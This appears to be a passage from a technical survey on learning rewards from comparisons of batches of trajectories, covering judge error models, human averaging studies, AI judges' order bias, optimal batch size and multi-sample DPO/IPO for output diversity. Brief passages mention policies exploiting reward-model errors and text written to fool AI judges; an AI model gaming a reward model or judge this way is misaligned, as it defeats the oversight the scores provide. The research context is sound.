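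The learner can also build the batch to match the known probabilities. The risky action produces the large payment one time in ten, so the learner can put one large payment and nine small ones in a batch and ask the judge to compare them with ten safe payments. The totals are 14.5 and 10, so one answer from an error-free judge is enough to show that the risky action is better on average. With ten risky trajectories drawn at random, the judge would favour the risky action only 65 per cent of the time. The constructed batch already accounts for the probabilities, so the judge only has to weigh the outcomes. To build it, the learner must recognize which outcomes are worth the same, which is easy with three payments but much harder with essays.

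In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much different kinds of comparison can reveal about a reward function when the data are unlimited. Comparisons of lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories) by expected return determine the reward function except for three kinds of change: multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, moving reward between steps in a way that shifts every trajectory's return equally, and altering rewards for events that cannot happen in the environment. None of these changes affects which policy is better in that environment.

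An error-free judge who compared batches of every possible composition would provide the same information as one who compared lotteries over trajectories, at least when the probabilities are fractions. Single comparisons with logistic errors provide slightly more, because the known error rate also fixes the scale of the reward. Error-free single comparisons provide less, and Skalse and colleagues note that they are not enough to find the best policy in a random environment. In theory, then, batches provide information that single comparisons lack when the judge is error-free, but not when the judge makes logistic errors. Skalse and colleagues stress that the logistic judge's advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

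Comparisons of long trajectories can sometimes replace comparisons of batches. A judge who compares a trajectory containing one large gain with another containing many small ones has to weigh the sizes of those gains. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments the error-free order of trajectory fragments determines the reward function up to a scale factor. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found consistent results in simulated grids without randomness in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. When labels were error-free and based on return, reward models led to good policies more often as the fragments grew from 1 step to 20.

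### Comparing policies as evidence about rewards

A learner can also use batch comparisons to fit the reward model. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) introduce policy comparisons as a new type of evidence about rewards, alongside demonstrations and comparisons of single trajectories. In their example, an expert watches recordings of two drivers and says which one drives better. If the expert makes no errors, the answer rules out every reward function that gives the other driver a higher expected return.

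The Rob-ReL algorithm considers all the reward functions that fit the evidence and finds the smallest and largest value gaps they allow between two policies. It reports the midpoint as its estimate and half the distance between the two extremes as the worst possible error. In a small road simulation, the evidence was one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three single comparisons. This allowed any gap from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL reported 0.2 with a possible error of 0.82. The true gap was 0.39.

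Six pieces of evidence had therefore not settled which policy was better. Asking an error-free judge to compare the two policies directly would have ruled out every negative value, leaving a range of 0 to 1.02. A large batch is most efficient here, because the judge answers exactly the question that the learner needs to answer.

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the expert compares the policies' expected returns, whereas a real judge sees only M trajectories from each. A reward model can allow for this by predicting the average return of the trajectories that the judge actually saw:

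P(the judge prefers D₁ to D₀) = σ(average of r̂ over D₁ − average of r̂ over D₀).

With the right link function, this formula is correct at any batch size, even M = 2, because it uses the answer only as information about those trajectories. The minimum batch sizes of the order of B²/Δ² matter for methods such as BSAD and Sign-SZPO, which use the answer to decide which policy is better.

### Wrong links, missing data and exploited errors

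Even a small error in the link function can mislead the learner when the decision depends on rare, extreme outcomes. Suppose the judge in the risky-versus-safe problem is logistic but gets distracted in 3 per cent of comparisons and answers at random. The judge now prefers the large payment to the safe one 98.5 per cent of the time instead of 99.99 per cent. A learner that assumes a purely logistic judge and compares risky trajectories only with safe ones infers a lead of 4.18 instead of 9, and a loss of 0.48 for the small payment. It estimates the risky action's advantage as

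0.1 × 4.18 − 0.9 × 0.48 ≈ −0.02,

and picks the safe action. More data would only make it more confident. Random answers do much less damage to a majority vote over batches, because they pull the probability towards one half without crossing it. With M = 10, the judge's preference for the risky action falls only from 58.8 to 58.6 per cent.

Gaps in the data affect both approaches. If no trajectory contains the large payment, neither a reward model nor a batch comparison can show what that payment is worth. Batch comparisons have one advantage here, because they usually use fresh trajectories from the policies under consideration, while a reward model may have to make predictions about behaviour that was rare or absent when the judge gave the answers.

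Knox and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any preference between fragments of equal length, but it can reverse which behaviour is best. A robot that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal should hurry, while one that gains 1 point for every step should avoid the goal. Comparing batches of equal-length fragments doesn't help, because the added amount cancels out of the averages too. Comparing complete episodes of different lengths does reveal the difference.

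A learner can also exploit errors in the reward model. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, but the model's predictions of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the policy with the highest prediction will look about 1.25 better than it is. Averaging over more trajectories doesn't help, because the error is in the model. To guard against unreliable predictions, Ren and Xie choose a model that fits the data reasonably well but gives the current policy a low value relative to the recorded behaviour. If a judge is still available, the learner can check the new policy directly by having the judge compare a batch from it with a batch from the old one.

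### Judges who reward good decisions

All of this assumes that judges score trajectories by their return. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were, and call this the regret model. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, and let V\*(s) be the expected return of acting as well as possible from the start. The regret of a trajectory is the total of what its actions gave up:

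regret(τ) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)].

The judge then prefers τ₁ to τ₀ with probability σ(regret(τ₀) − regret(τ₁)).

In the risky-versus-safe problem, the best available value is 1.45. The risky action has zero regret even when its return is only 0.5, because it was the right choice, and the safe action has a regret of 0.45. A logistic judge who scores by regret, with γ = 1, therefore prefers any risky trajectory to any safe one with probability σ(0.45) = 0.61. A judge who scored by return would reach that probability only with batches of unlimited size. The regret judge needs just one trajectory on each side, but must already know the odds and the best action.

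Judges who go by return and judges who go by regret agree about very large batches. A policy's expected regret is the best possible value minus its own value, so the expected regrets of two policies differ by the gap between their values. A comparison between large batches of complete trajectories therefore means the same thing whichever kind of judge makes it.

A learner that wrongly assumes preferences are based on return can still perform well. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) show that such a learner approximates the optimal advantage, Q\* − V\*, and treats it as the reward. A perfect approximation would leave the best policies unchanged. In their simulations with finite data, the learner still performed decently, but when episodes varied in length, the data had to include fragments that continued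 past the end of an episode.

The 2022 paper tested both kinds of judge, written as programs, in random environments that were grids of 25 squares. Safe and risky squares both ended the episode. A safe square gave a reward of 50, while a risky square gave either a high or a low reward with equal probability. Each reward model learned from 3,000 pairs of three-step fragments. The learner assumed the correct kind of judge but always used a logistic link. The table shows the number of environments, out of 10, in which the resulting policy was close to optimal.

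| Risky square pays | Average | Return judge, error-free | Return judge, logistic | Regret judge, either type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of the rows are easy. When the risky square gives a reward of 1 or −50, even its better outcome is worse than the safe square, so knowing the order of the outcomes is enough to choose correctly. When it gives 100 or −1, its average reward is so close to 50 that either choice is nearly optimal. The other two rows require the learner to know the sizes of the rewards, and the error-free return judge fails both.

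The logistic return judge fails when the risky square gives a reward of 1,000 or −50, because the outcomes are at least 100 points apart and the judge never makes a visible mistake. Its success in the last row is harder to explain, because the outcomes there are at least 50 points apart, which is still far too much for a visible mistake. The success may depend on how the fitting procedure selected among reward functions that fit the labels equally well.

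The regret judge's perfect score shows how useful such judgements would be, but the program calculated them from the true value of every action, whereas a person might misjudge the odds. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that a learner using the regret model can then misinterpret the judge's false beliefs as goals. They propose that people score a fragment by its return so far plus their estimate of the return that will follow. If a judge sees the delivery robot enter the park but not whether it meets a crowd, this estimate already averages over both possibilities.

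Marklund and Van Roy think lotteries over endless trajectories contain too much data for a person to process. They prove that preferences between fragments can replace preferences between lotteries if people prefer one fragment to another exactly when they prefer the range of futures they imagine for it. The learner fits the rewards and the person's estimates of those futures separately and keeps only the rewards, so the estimates don't have to be right.

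The evidence from people comes only from tasks without luck. Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers about a simulated delivery task in which every action had a predictable result. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better than the return model and led to better policies. The study doesn't show how people judge a bad gamble that happened to turn out well. The researchers suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

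## Can people judge the average quality of a batch?

People can average a rapid sequence of numbers well, but it is less clear that they can judge the average quality of a batch of trajectories. In the studies closest to a batch comparison, people often picked the better policy from a few clips, but a single striking clip could mislead them.

Zhang and colleagues expected moderately sized batches to be about as easy to judge as single trajectories, but Zhang and Ying later warned that people may not combine many returns accurately. Neither paper tests whether people can judge batches. The 2024 paper also assumes that people score a trajectory by its expected reward even if the reward is random.

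### Comparing groups of robot runs

The most direct evidence comes from Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*. They trained a simulated robot to search houses for objects, using a policy that takes five weights as input. The weights set the priority of saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. They wanted to find the right weights for a user's situation, such as fetching something at midnight without waking a child.

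The user watches two groups of M trajectories, generated with different weights, and says which group is better. Each answer rules out some possible weights. The table shows how closely the estimated weights matched those chosen by experts, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Each row compares different group sizes with the same total number of trajectories shown.

| Trajectories shown | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 5 |
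|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers then showed people pairs of runs generated for different situations and asked which run suited a given situation. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With weights learned from 100 trajectories, people picked the intended run 55 per cent of the time for M = 1, 65 per cent for M = 2 and 59 per cent for M = 5.

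Groups of two did best in both tests, but this doesn't prove that people judge pairs of runs more accurately than single runs. The method for groups eliminates weights after each answer, while the method for single comparisons only finds the weights that make the answers most probable. The low scores at M = 1 may therefore reflect the fitting method. In several of the paper's example weightings, the main objective gets 0.6 and the other four get 0.1 each. Putting all the weight on one randomly chosen objective would score 0.32 on average against such weightings, so the weights fitted from 50 single comparisons scored little better than a random guess.

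The drop from M = 2 to M = 5 is also hard to interpret. People may have judged the larger groups less accurately, or 10 answers may have contained less information than 25. And the groups came from deliberately different weights, whereas with an algorithm such as Sign-SZPO, people compare two nearly identical policies.

Hwang and colleagues' theory compares two groups by pairing their runs rather than averaging their quality. A group wins if it has the better run in more than a set share of the pairs, such as two thirds. They prove that with groups of five, the chance of choosing the wrong group is below 5 per cent if people judge each pair correctly about 67 per cent of the time. By direct calculation, the right group then wins 46 per cent of the time, the wrong one wins 4.5 per cent of the time, and neither wins in the remaining 49 per cent.

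A judge who followed this rule would still get the risky-versus-safe problem wrong. The risky action wins only one pair in ten, so larger groups would make the judge more likely to choose the safe action. The people in the study only had to say which group they preferred, so they may have averaged, counted pairs or gone by the most memorable run.

### Choosing an agent from a few clips

Researchers who study how to explain AI systems have also asked people to compare sets of behaviour. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) showed 40 people five short clips of one AI agent playing Pac-Man beside five clips of another, and asked which agent they would like to play on their behalf. A correct choice earned ten cents. The three agents in the study had average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826, but the clips did not show the score.

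The researchers chose either the first five clips of the game, five random clips, or five "highlights" from moments when the choice of action mattered most. The odds of choosing the better player were 2.4 times as high with highlights as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with opening clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with highlights as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high when the highlights were also varied.

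Highlights reveal skill better than random samples do, but batch comparisons need random samples. Highlights over-represent critical moments, so their average doesn't approach the policy's value, and a judge who watched a thousand of them could still have the wrong idea of how an ordinary game goes.

Opening clips misled people most when they compared the best player with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. Amir and Amir suspect that the best player took more risks early in the game. Participants also relied on single events. One rejected a player because it "gets caught by the ghosts at least once". The researchers warn that people may give such events too much or too little weight unless they know how often the events happen.

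People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they compared the middle player with the best one, they chose correctly more often with highlights than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people don't realize what a short summary leaves out.

Small samples also make policies look more different than they are. With the normal returns used earlier (a standard deviation of 1 and a value gap of 0.2), the returns of two single trajectories differ by 1.14 on average, while the averages of two batches of 100 differ by only 0.21. Choosing between single trajectories may therefore feel easier, even though an error-free judge picks the better policy far less often that way.

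A later study shows that a single clip can skew people's judgment of an agent. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) asked 74 people to compare agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent scored 110,000 on average, and the others scored 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw five highlights of each agent struggled to identify the best one. Several thought it was indecisive, which the researchers attribute to one clip of the frog leaping between logs.

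Other participants, who saw both agents start from the same situation and act differently, did significantly better in all three comparisons. This fits Zhang and colleagues' conjecture that a shared starting state makes batches easier to judge. However, the researchers had also selected situations where the agents' choices led to very different results, which alone would have helped participants.

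In a second experiment, with 45 people and simulated cars, all five highlight clips of one car happened to show it in the bottom lane. People often inferred that the car tended to drive there, which was reasonable given the clips but wrong because the clips were unrepresentative.

Both teams always used five clips per agent, so their results don't show how accuracy changes with M. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 82 people saw four highlights, six highlights or one continuous sequence, but the type of clip changed along with the number. A direct test would vary only the number of random trajectories and record accuracy and judging time. It could also have people rate how hard each judgment was. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) did this for choices between two robots, using a nine-point scale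 from "very easy" to "very hard".

People are also willing to judge much longer material. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), participants predicted which of three coding agents would do best, read replays of their work side by side, and then ranked the agents. Some participants changed their minds about which software setup was better, but that doesn't show whether their new rankings were more accurate.

### Averaging numbers

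Psychologists have measured averaging more precisely by using numbers instead of behaviour. Brezis, Bronfman and Usher (2015), in *Adaptive Spontaneous Transitions between Two Mechanisms of Numerical Averaging*, showed people 4, 8 or 16 two-digit numbers, two per second, and asked for the average. Accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of items, and people answered faster when there were more items.

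The researchers conclude that people calculate when there are four numbers and form an overall impression when there are 16. People who took longer were more accurate with four numbers but not with 16. When the researchers sped up the display to ten numbers per second, people relied on impressions and still did well.

*Extracting Summary Statistics of Rapid Numerical Sequences* (Rosenbaum, Glickman and Usher, 2021) reports four experiments with 100 people in total. People saw numbers at a rate of four per second and estimated their average. Their estimates became more precise as the sequences grew longer, although individuals varied. This is the opposite of what Zhang and Ying fear. Precision may improve because people misperceive each number slightly and these errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, the error in the average shrinks with the square root of M.

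A minority of people used a cruder method, taking the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers. In the risky-versus-safe problem, this would make the risky batch look good whenever it contained at least one payment of 10, because the midpoint between 0.5 and 10 is 5.25 at any batch size. At M = 20, such a judge would correctly prefer the risky batch 88 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a judge who averages perfectly.

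That success is an accident. In the earlier example, one option always returns 10, and the better one returns 11 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. A single 2 lowers the midpoint to 6.5. At M = 20, the midpoint judge picks the better option only 12 per cent of the time, while a judge who averages perfectly picks it 68 per cent. Larger batches make the midpoint judge worse because they are more likely to contain a 2.

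People may also give some items more weight than others. *The influence of attention on value integration* describes work by Tsetsos and colleagues in which people gave more weight to recently seen values, and to either high or low values depending on how the experimenters framed the task. A model in which earlier values gradually fade could account for the data.

If earlier trajectories fade from a person's judgment, there is a limit to how much a large batch can help. Suppose each new trajectory reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 20 per cent. A batch of ten then averages out chance variation only as well as 7.3 equally weighted trajectories would, and no batch, however large, does better than nine would.

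Unequal attention to high and low values can reverse a choice. In the risky-versus-safe problem, a judge who gave each payment of 0.5 twice the weight of a payment of 10 would, in the long run, value the risky action at

(0.1 × 10 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.

That equals the safe action's return. If the judge gave the low payments any more weight, larger batches would make the wrong choice more certain.

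Random and systematic errors need different remedies. *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes* distinguishes the two for experiences that unfold over time. Noise in perceiving values is symmetric and doesn't consistently favour the worse option, but fading memory and a penalty for a bad ending can. Repeating the questions averages out the noise but not a bias that affects every answer in the same way. Varying the order of the trajectories would at least stop the same one from always coming last.

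### Why trajectories may be harder than numbers

Judges can average numbers on a screen directly, but they first have to turn each trajectory in a batch into something like a score, perhaps by weighing the delivery robot's speed against a dented parcel. Scoring mistakes might cancel out across the batch, as errors in perceiving numbers seem to. But if a judge cares too little about dents, that error affects every delivery and remains in the average.

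Memory is a bigger problem too. Sixteen numbers at two per second take only eight seconds, while two batches of 16 one-minute deliveries take 32 minutes to watch, and by the end the judge may remember only a few deliveries from the first batch. Showing the batches side by side would help with short texts or still images, but less with videos, because people can't watch them all at once with equal attention.

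The number experiments also did not cover the cases where batches matter most. Two-digit numbers differ by less than a factor of ten, whereas the risky action's rewards differ by a factor of 20 and the large one is rare. People in these two studies estimated the average of a sequence, but comparing batches means comparing two averages that may be close. The results make it plausible that people can roughly judge the average quality of 16 short, similar trajectories if the quality of each is obvious at a glance, but they give much less support for the same claim about 16 essays.

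### Instructions and other aids

Instructions can change what people judge, although nobody in the following experiments had to average a batch. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make people's choices match the preference model that a learning algorithm assumes. Participants compared pairs of short paths in a simulated delivery task. Some groups received help judging paths by return, and others by regret, the shortfall from the best decisions. The table shows whether their choices moved significantly closer to the intended model than a control group's.

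| Help given | People per group | Return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant score on screen | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Training on the same task | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | yes | no |
| A reworded question | 9 | yes, slightly | no |

Showing people the score worked best as a proof of concept, but it requires knowing the rewards, in which case no human judge is needed. Training is more practical, but people who had to learn to calculate regret and then learn a new task got tired and reported more trouble focusing. Closer agreement with the preference model also didn't guarantee a better result. On the original task, people trained to judge by return did so, but reward models fitted to their answers performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the return model itself.

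The reworded questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The researchers also tried reworded questions in a version of the task where a vehicle entering a tunnel came out of another at random. They asked one group of ten people about decision-making and another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The second question was meant to make people consider both the reward so far and the prospects from where the path ended.

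Neither question moved people significantly towards the intended model, and the second moved them significantly towards regret. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but it suggests that wording alone is an unreliable way to control how people deal with luck. So telling judges to "compare the averages" might not be enough to make them do it. Practice on batches with known averages would be more promising, and would also show which judges can compare averages.

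Another solution is to let a computer do the averaging. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to adjust the reward function for a simulated moon lander until it matched an expert's preferences. The practitioners all saw the same 15 pairs of clips, along with the return that their current reward function gave each clip. The researchers had 148 pairs but showed only 15 to avoid overwhelming them.

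Six of the practitioners also saw one overall score for how well their settings agreed with the expert. Landers trained on their reward functions touched down on the target in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for landers trained on the other five practitioners' functions. The six also reported a 30 per cent lower workload. Everyone had the returns needed to check the agreement pair by pair, so the benefit seems to have come from the computer combining the results. With only eleven people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

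Judges could score each trajectory in a batch separately, and a computer could then average the scores. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) had people rate single trajectories on scales with labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Participants reported a low workload, and the paper cites earlier work by White and colleagues in which people found rating less demanding than comparing.

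Averaging ratings works only if the gaps between them match the differences in value. Suppose a judge rates the small payment in the risky-versus-safe problem as bad, the safe one as neutral and the large one as good, and a computer counts these as 0, 1 and 2. The risky action then averages 0.2 and the safe action 1, so the computer wrongly picks the safe action. A scale from 0 to 10 would avoid this if people used it consistently.

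### AI models as judges

An AI judge can read a large batch without getting tired, but published tests of AI judges mostly cover tasks other than comparing batches. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) divides the uses of AI judges into scoring one response, comparing two responses and ranking a list. None of these requires the judge to decide which of two batches is better on average.

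The known biases in comparing pairs of responses would probably affect batch comparisons too. According to the paper's review of earlier work, AI judges agree with humans more when they compare two responses than when they score each one alone. But comparison makes AI judges sensitive to the order of the responses, and makes both AI and human judges more susceptible to superficial features such as length and tone. Scoring responses one at a time is more vulnerable to text written to fool the judge.

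*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested AI judges on software tasks and found that reversing the order of two responses often changed the verdict. On code translation, the two best methods were right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing between the first response, the second response and a tie. Some of the most consistent methods were barely more accurate than guessing. The models tested included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what AI judges can do now.

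Order effects matter more as batches grow. In the earlier example, returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the value gap is 0.2. If a judge adds 0.3 to the average of whichever set comes first but makes no other errors, and the order is random, accuracy stays at about 56 per cent for comparisons of single trajectories. At M = 100, it falls from 92 to 62 per cent, because the bias is larger than the typical difference between the sets.

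The problem appears when the judge is asked about the same two sets in both orders. At M = 100, it picks the same set both times in only 24 per cent of cases, but those consistent answers are almost always right. Discarding the contradictory answers and taking a majority vote of the rest would reliably find the better policy. This is easy with an AI judge, but a person might remember their first answer.

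An AI judge can score every trajectory and a program can calculate the mean, so the judge also doesn't need to average the batch itself. This is the same as using the judge as a reward model, and the policy may likewise learn to exploit errors in the scores.

### The best batch size for an hour of judging

Larger batches average out luck, but they take longer to judge and may increase the judge's error. A simple model shows how these effects combine. It makes the following assumptions:

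- Returns are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the value gap is 0.2.
- The judge perceives the difference between the two averages with a random, unbiased error, which has a standard deviation e of 0.32 when M = 1.
- Watching a trajectory takes half a minute, and each comparison takes one more minute for reading the question and deciding. A comparison therefore takes 1 + M minutes.
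- The judge compares fresh batches until a majority vote is right about 95 per cent of the time, without getting tired.

The chance that one comparison is right is

P(correct) = Φ(0.2 / √(2/M + e²)).

Nobody has measured how e depends on M for trajectories, so the table shows the hours of judging needed under three possibilities. In the first, e² is 0.1/M, as it would be if the judge's errors on individual trajectories cancelled out. In the second, e² stays at 0.1, as the standard model of a batch comparison assumes. In the third, e² is 0.1 × M, as it might be if the judge lost track of large batches.

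| M | Error shrinks | Error stays the same | Error grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 23.1 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 77.7 |

If the error grows with batch size, the best size is two trajectories on each side, which saves about 15 per cent of the time that single comparisons would take. If the error stays the same, the best size is four or five, which saves about 30 per cent. If it shrinks, larger batches keep helping, but most of the benefit comes from the first few trajectories.

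When the value gap is small, the time needed is roughly proportional to

(a + 2wM) × (2/M + e²),

where a is the fixed time per comparison and w is the time per trajectory, both in minutes. With a constant error, this is smallest at

M = √(a/w) / e.

The best batch size depends heavily on the fixed time. If the fixed time is zero, judging time is proportional to 2M, and single comparisons are best whether the error grows or stays constant. If it rises to five minutes, perhaps because each prompt is long, the best size is ten with a constant error and three with a growing one. If people can skim a trajectory in three seconds instead of 30, the best size with a constant error is about 14. If the judge's error is 1 instead of 0.32, batches save no time even if the error doesn't grow. As long as the value gap is small, its exact value changes the number of hours but hardly affects the best size.

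The normal distribution is the most important assumption, because it guarantees that single comparisons favour the better policy. Returns vary more in the risky-versus-safe problem, so the calculation increases the judge's error to match. Even if that error grows with M, the best batch size is six, and the vote takes about 13 hours. At M = 1 and M = 2, the same judge favours the safe action, so more hours of judging would not help.

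## What can groups of outputs show that single outputs cannot?

A group of outputs can show how a system's outputs vary, for example whether its pictures of doctors ever include women. The batch comparisons described so far group trajectories only to estimate average return more accurately, and each trajectory has a return of its own. Diversity, bias and randomness are properties only of the whole distribution of outputs. Research on training with groups often uses them both to improve estimates of an average and to assess these properties, which makes its results hard to interpret.

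### When no answer is better than another

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a random digit from 0 to 9. No digit is a better answer than any other, so every answer has the same return, r. The value of any policy is then

V(π) = π(0) r + … + π(9) r = r,

whether the chatbot picks each digit equally often or always answers 7. A judge of average returns could only toss a coin between two batches, however large. Giving the digits different returns would make matters worse, because the best policy would then be to repeat the digit with the highest return.

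A return for a whole group can express the preference. The simplest version gives a pair of digits 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Its expected value is

1 − (π(0)² + … + π(9)²),

which is Simpson's diversity index. It is 0 for a chatbot that always answers 7 and 0.9, the highest possible, for one that picks evenly. Suppose a judge sees two digits from each of two chatbots, prefers the pair that differs, and tosses a coin if both pairs differ or both match. If one chatbot picks evenly and the other answers 7 in 97 per cent of cases, the judge prefers the even one 92 per cent of the time. If the other answers 7 in only 20 per cent of cases, that falls to 50.6 per cent. Groups of two are therefore enough in principle, but detecting a slight bias takes many queries.

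Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 10, and it answered 7 in 97 per cent of calls. For numbers from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls. Newer models have the same problem. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested how well 11 models could sample from 15 distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models failed on all 15.

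Training on single comparisons may contribute to this, but it isn't the only cause. Jang and colleagues measured the mismatch between a model's answers and the requested distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. For OLMo-2, it rose from 0.24 before any fine-tuning to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. It then rose to 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

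More variety can make a group of outputs worse. If a user asks a chatbot to simulate a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a judge who always prefers the more varied group of flips will push the chatbot towards 50 per cent. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) therefore tests whether repeated outputs match a target distribution instead of just measuring how varied they are.

### Replacing one response's score with a group's average

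*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, which Wang and colleagues first released in 2024, adapts two existing training methods to groups. One is DPO and the other is identity preference optimization (IPO). Both learn from records of a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₀, and both compare the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref. For each response they calculate

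ℓ(y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

which is positive if training has made the response more likely. DPO treats βℓ(y) as the response's return, where β is a constant, and fits the Bradley–Terry model by minimizing

−log σ(β[ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₀)]).

IPO instead aims for a fixed difference, c, by minimizing

(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₀) − c)².

The group versions, mDPO and mIPO, use the probability that the model produces a whole group of M independent responses, which is the product of their individual probabilities. Taking the M-th root adjusts for group size, and taking the logarithm then gives the average of the individual log-probabilities. Each ℓ(y) in the two formulas therefore becomes ℓ̄(G), the average of ℓ over a group. When M = 1, the methods are the same as ordinary DPO and IPO.

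To see how this encourages evenness, suppose the preferred group contains every digit equally often. Its average log-probability is

(log π(0) + … + log π(9)) / 10.

The logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so moving probability from a common digit to a rare one raises the average. For a chatbot that answers 7 97 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly, the average is −5.14. The average is highest, at −2.30, when all ten digits are equally likely.

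If the rejected group comes from the untrained chatbot, 7 makes up 97 per cent of it but only 10 per cent of the preferred group, so training makes 7 less likely and the other digits more likely. The mDPO loss keeps falling as the probability of 7 approaches zero, so nothing in the formula stops training at an even distribution.

mIPO stops when the difference reaches c. Wang and colleagues' random-number experiment used c = 5. In this example, that would leave the chatbot answering 7 in 9.4 per cent of cases, if training treats the other nine digits alike. But the target has to suit the original bias. If the chatbot had started by answering 7 half the time, the same target would almost eliminate 7.

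Wang and colleagues also added a term that directly raises the log-probability of the preferred responses, because without it the model tended to give numbers outside the requested range. That term does have its optimum at the even distribution.

### When a few responses stand in for a distribution

The methods are meant to compare the average of ℓ over everything each source might produce, but in practice they use M responses from each. With IPO, the resulting error has a simple form. Let D be the true difference between the two averages, D̂ the estimate from the groups, and v₁ and v₀ the variances of ℓ among preferred and rejected responses. Then

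E[(D̂ − c)²] = (D − c)² + (v₁ + v₀)/M.

The last term comes only from the random sampling of responses. mIPO estimates the two variances from the groups and subtracts the term, which makes the result correct on average. Estimating the variances requires at least two responses in each group.

Ordinary IPO has M = 1 and no correction, so it keeps the last term in full. That term is smallest when ℓ is the same for every response, meaning that training has not changed their relative probabilities. The term therefore works against making the digits more even. In the example with c = 5, a chatbot trained with ordinary IPO would answer 7 in 18 per cent of cases. Groups of five would reduce this to 11 per cent without the correction and 9.4 per cent with it.

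Single pairs help because each label records which source a digit came from, and 7 is far more common among the rejected digits than among the preferred ones. This pattern is in the dataset as a whole. Preferring 3 to 7 makes no sense as a judgement, so a judge who looked at one pair at a time would have labelled the digits at random, and the pattern would have disappeared.

DPO's loss has no equally simple correction. Suppose β[ℓ̄(G₁) − ℓ̄(G₀)] is 2 for half of the sampled groups and −2 for the other half. The true difference is zero, which gives a loss of 0.69, but the sampled losses average 1.13. Larger groups reduce this error. In a small simulation by Wang and colleagues, the corrected estimate was more accurate with few samples, but its advantage nearly disappeared with many.

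### Random numbers, portraits and stories

Wang and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B to give random whole numbers within a stated range. Each of the roughly 3,000 training pairs contained a preferred group of evenly distributed numbers and a rejected group of unevenly distributed ones, with M = 5. On 100 new prompts, mIPO gave a more even distribution than IPO 95 per cent of the time, and mDPO beat DPO 80 per cent of the time. IPO and DPO beat a supervised baseline 98 and 99 per cent of the time, so training on single pairs had already helped. The win rates don't measure the size of these improvements.

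The second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and portraits of people in 50 occupations. For each occupation, the preferred group had six images, one for every combination of two genders and three races. The rejected group came from the original model. The table gives Simpson's index for occupations left out of training.

| | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | mDPO, M = 6 | Highest possible |
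|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.283 | 0.353 | 0.5 |
| Race | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.516 | 0.667 |

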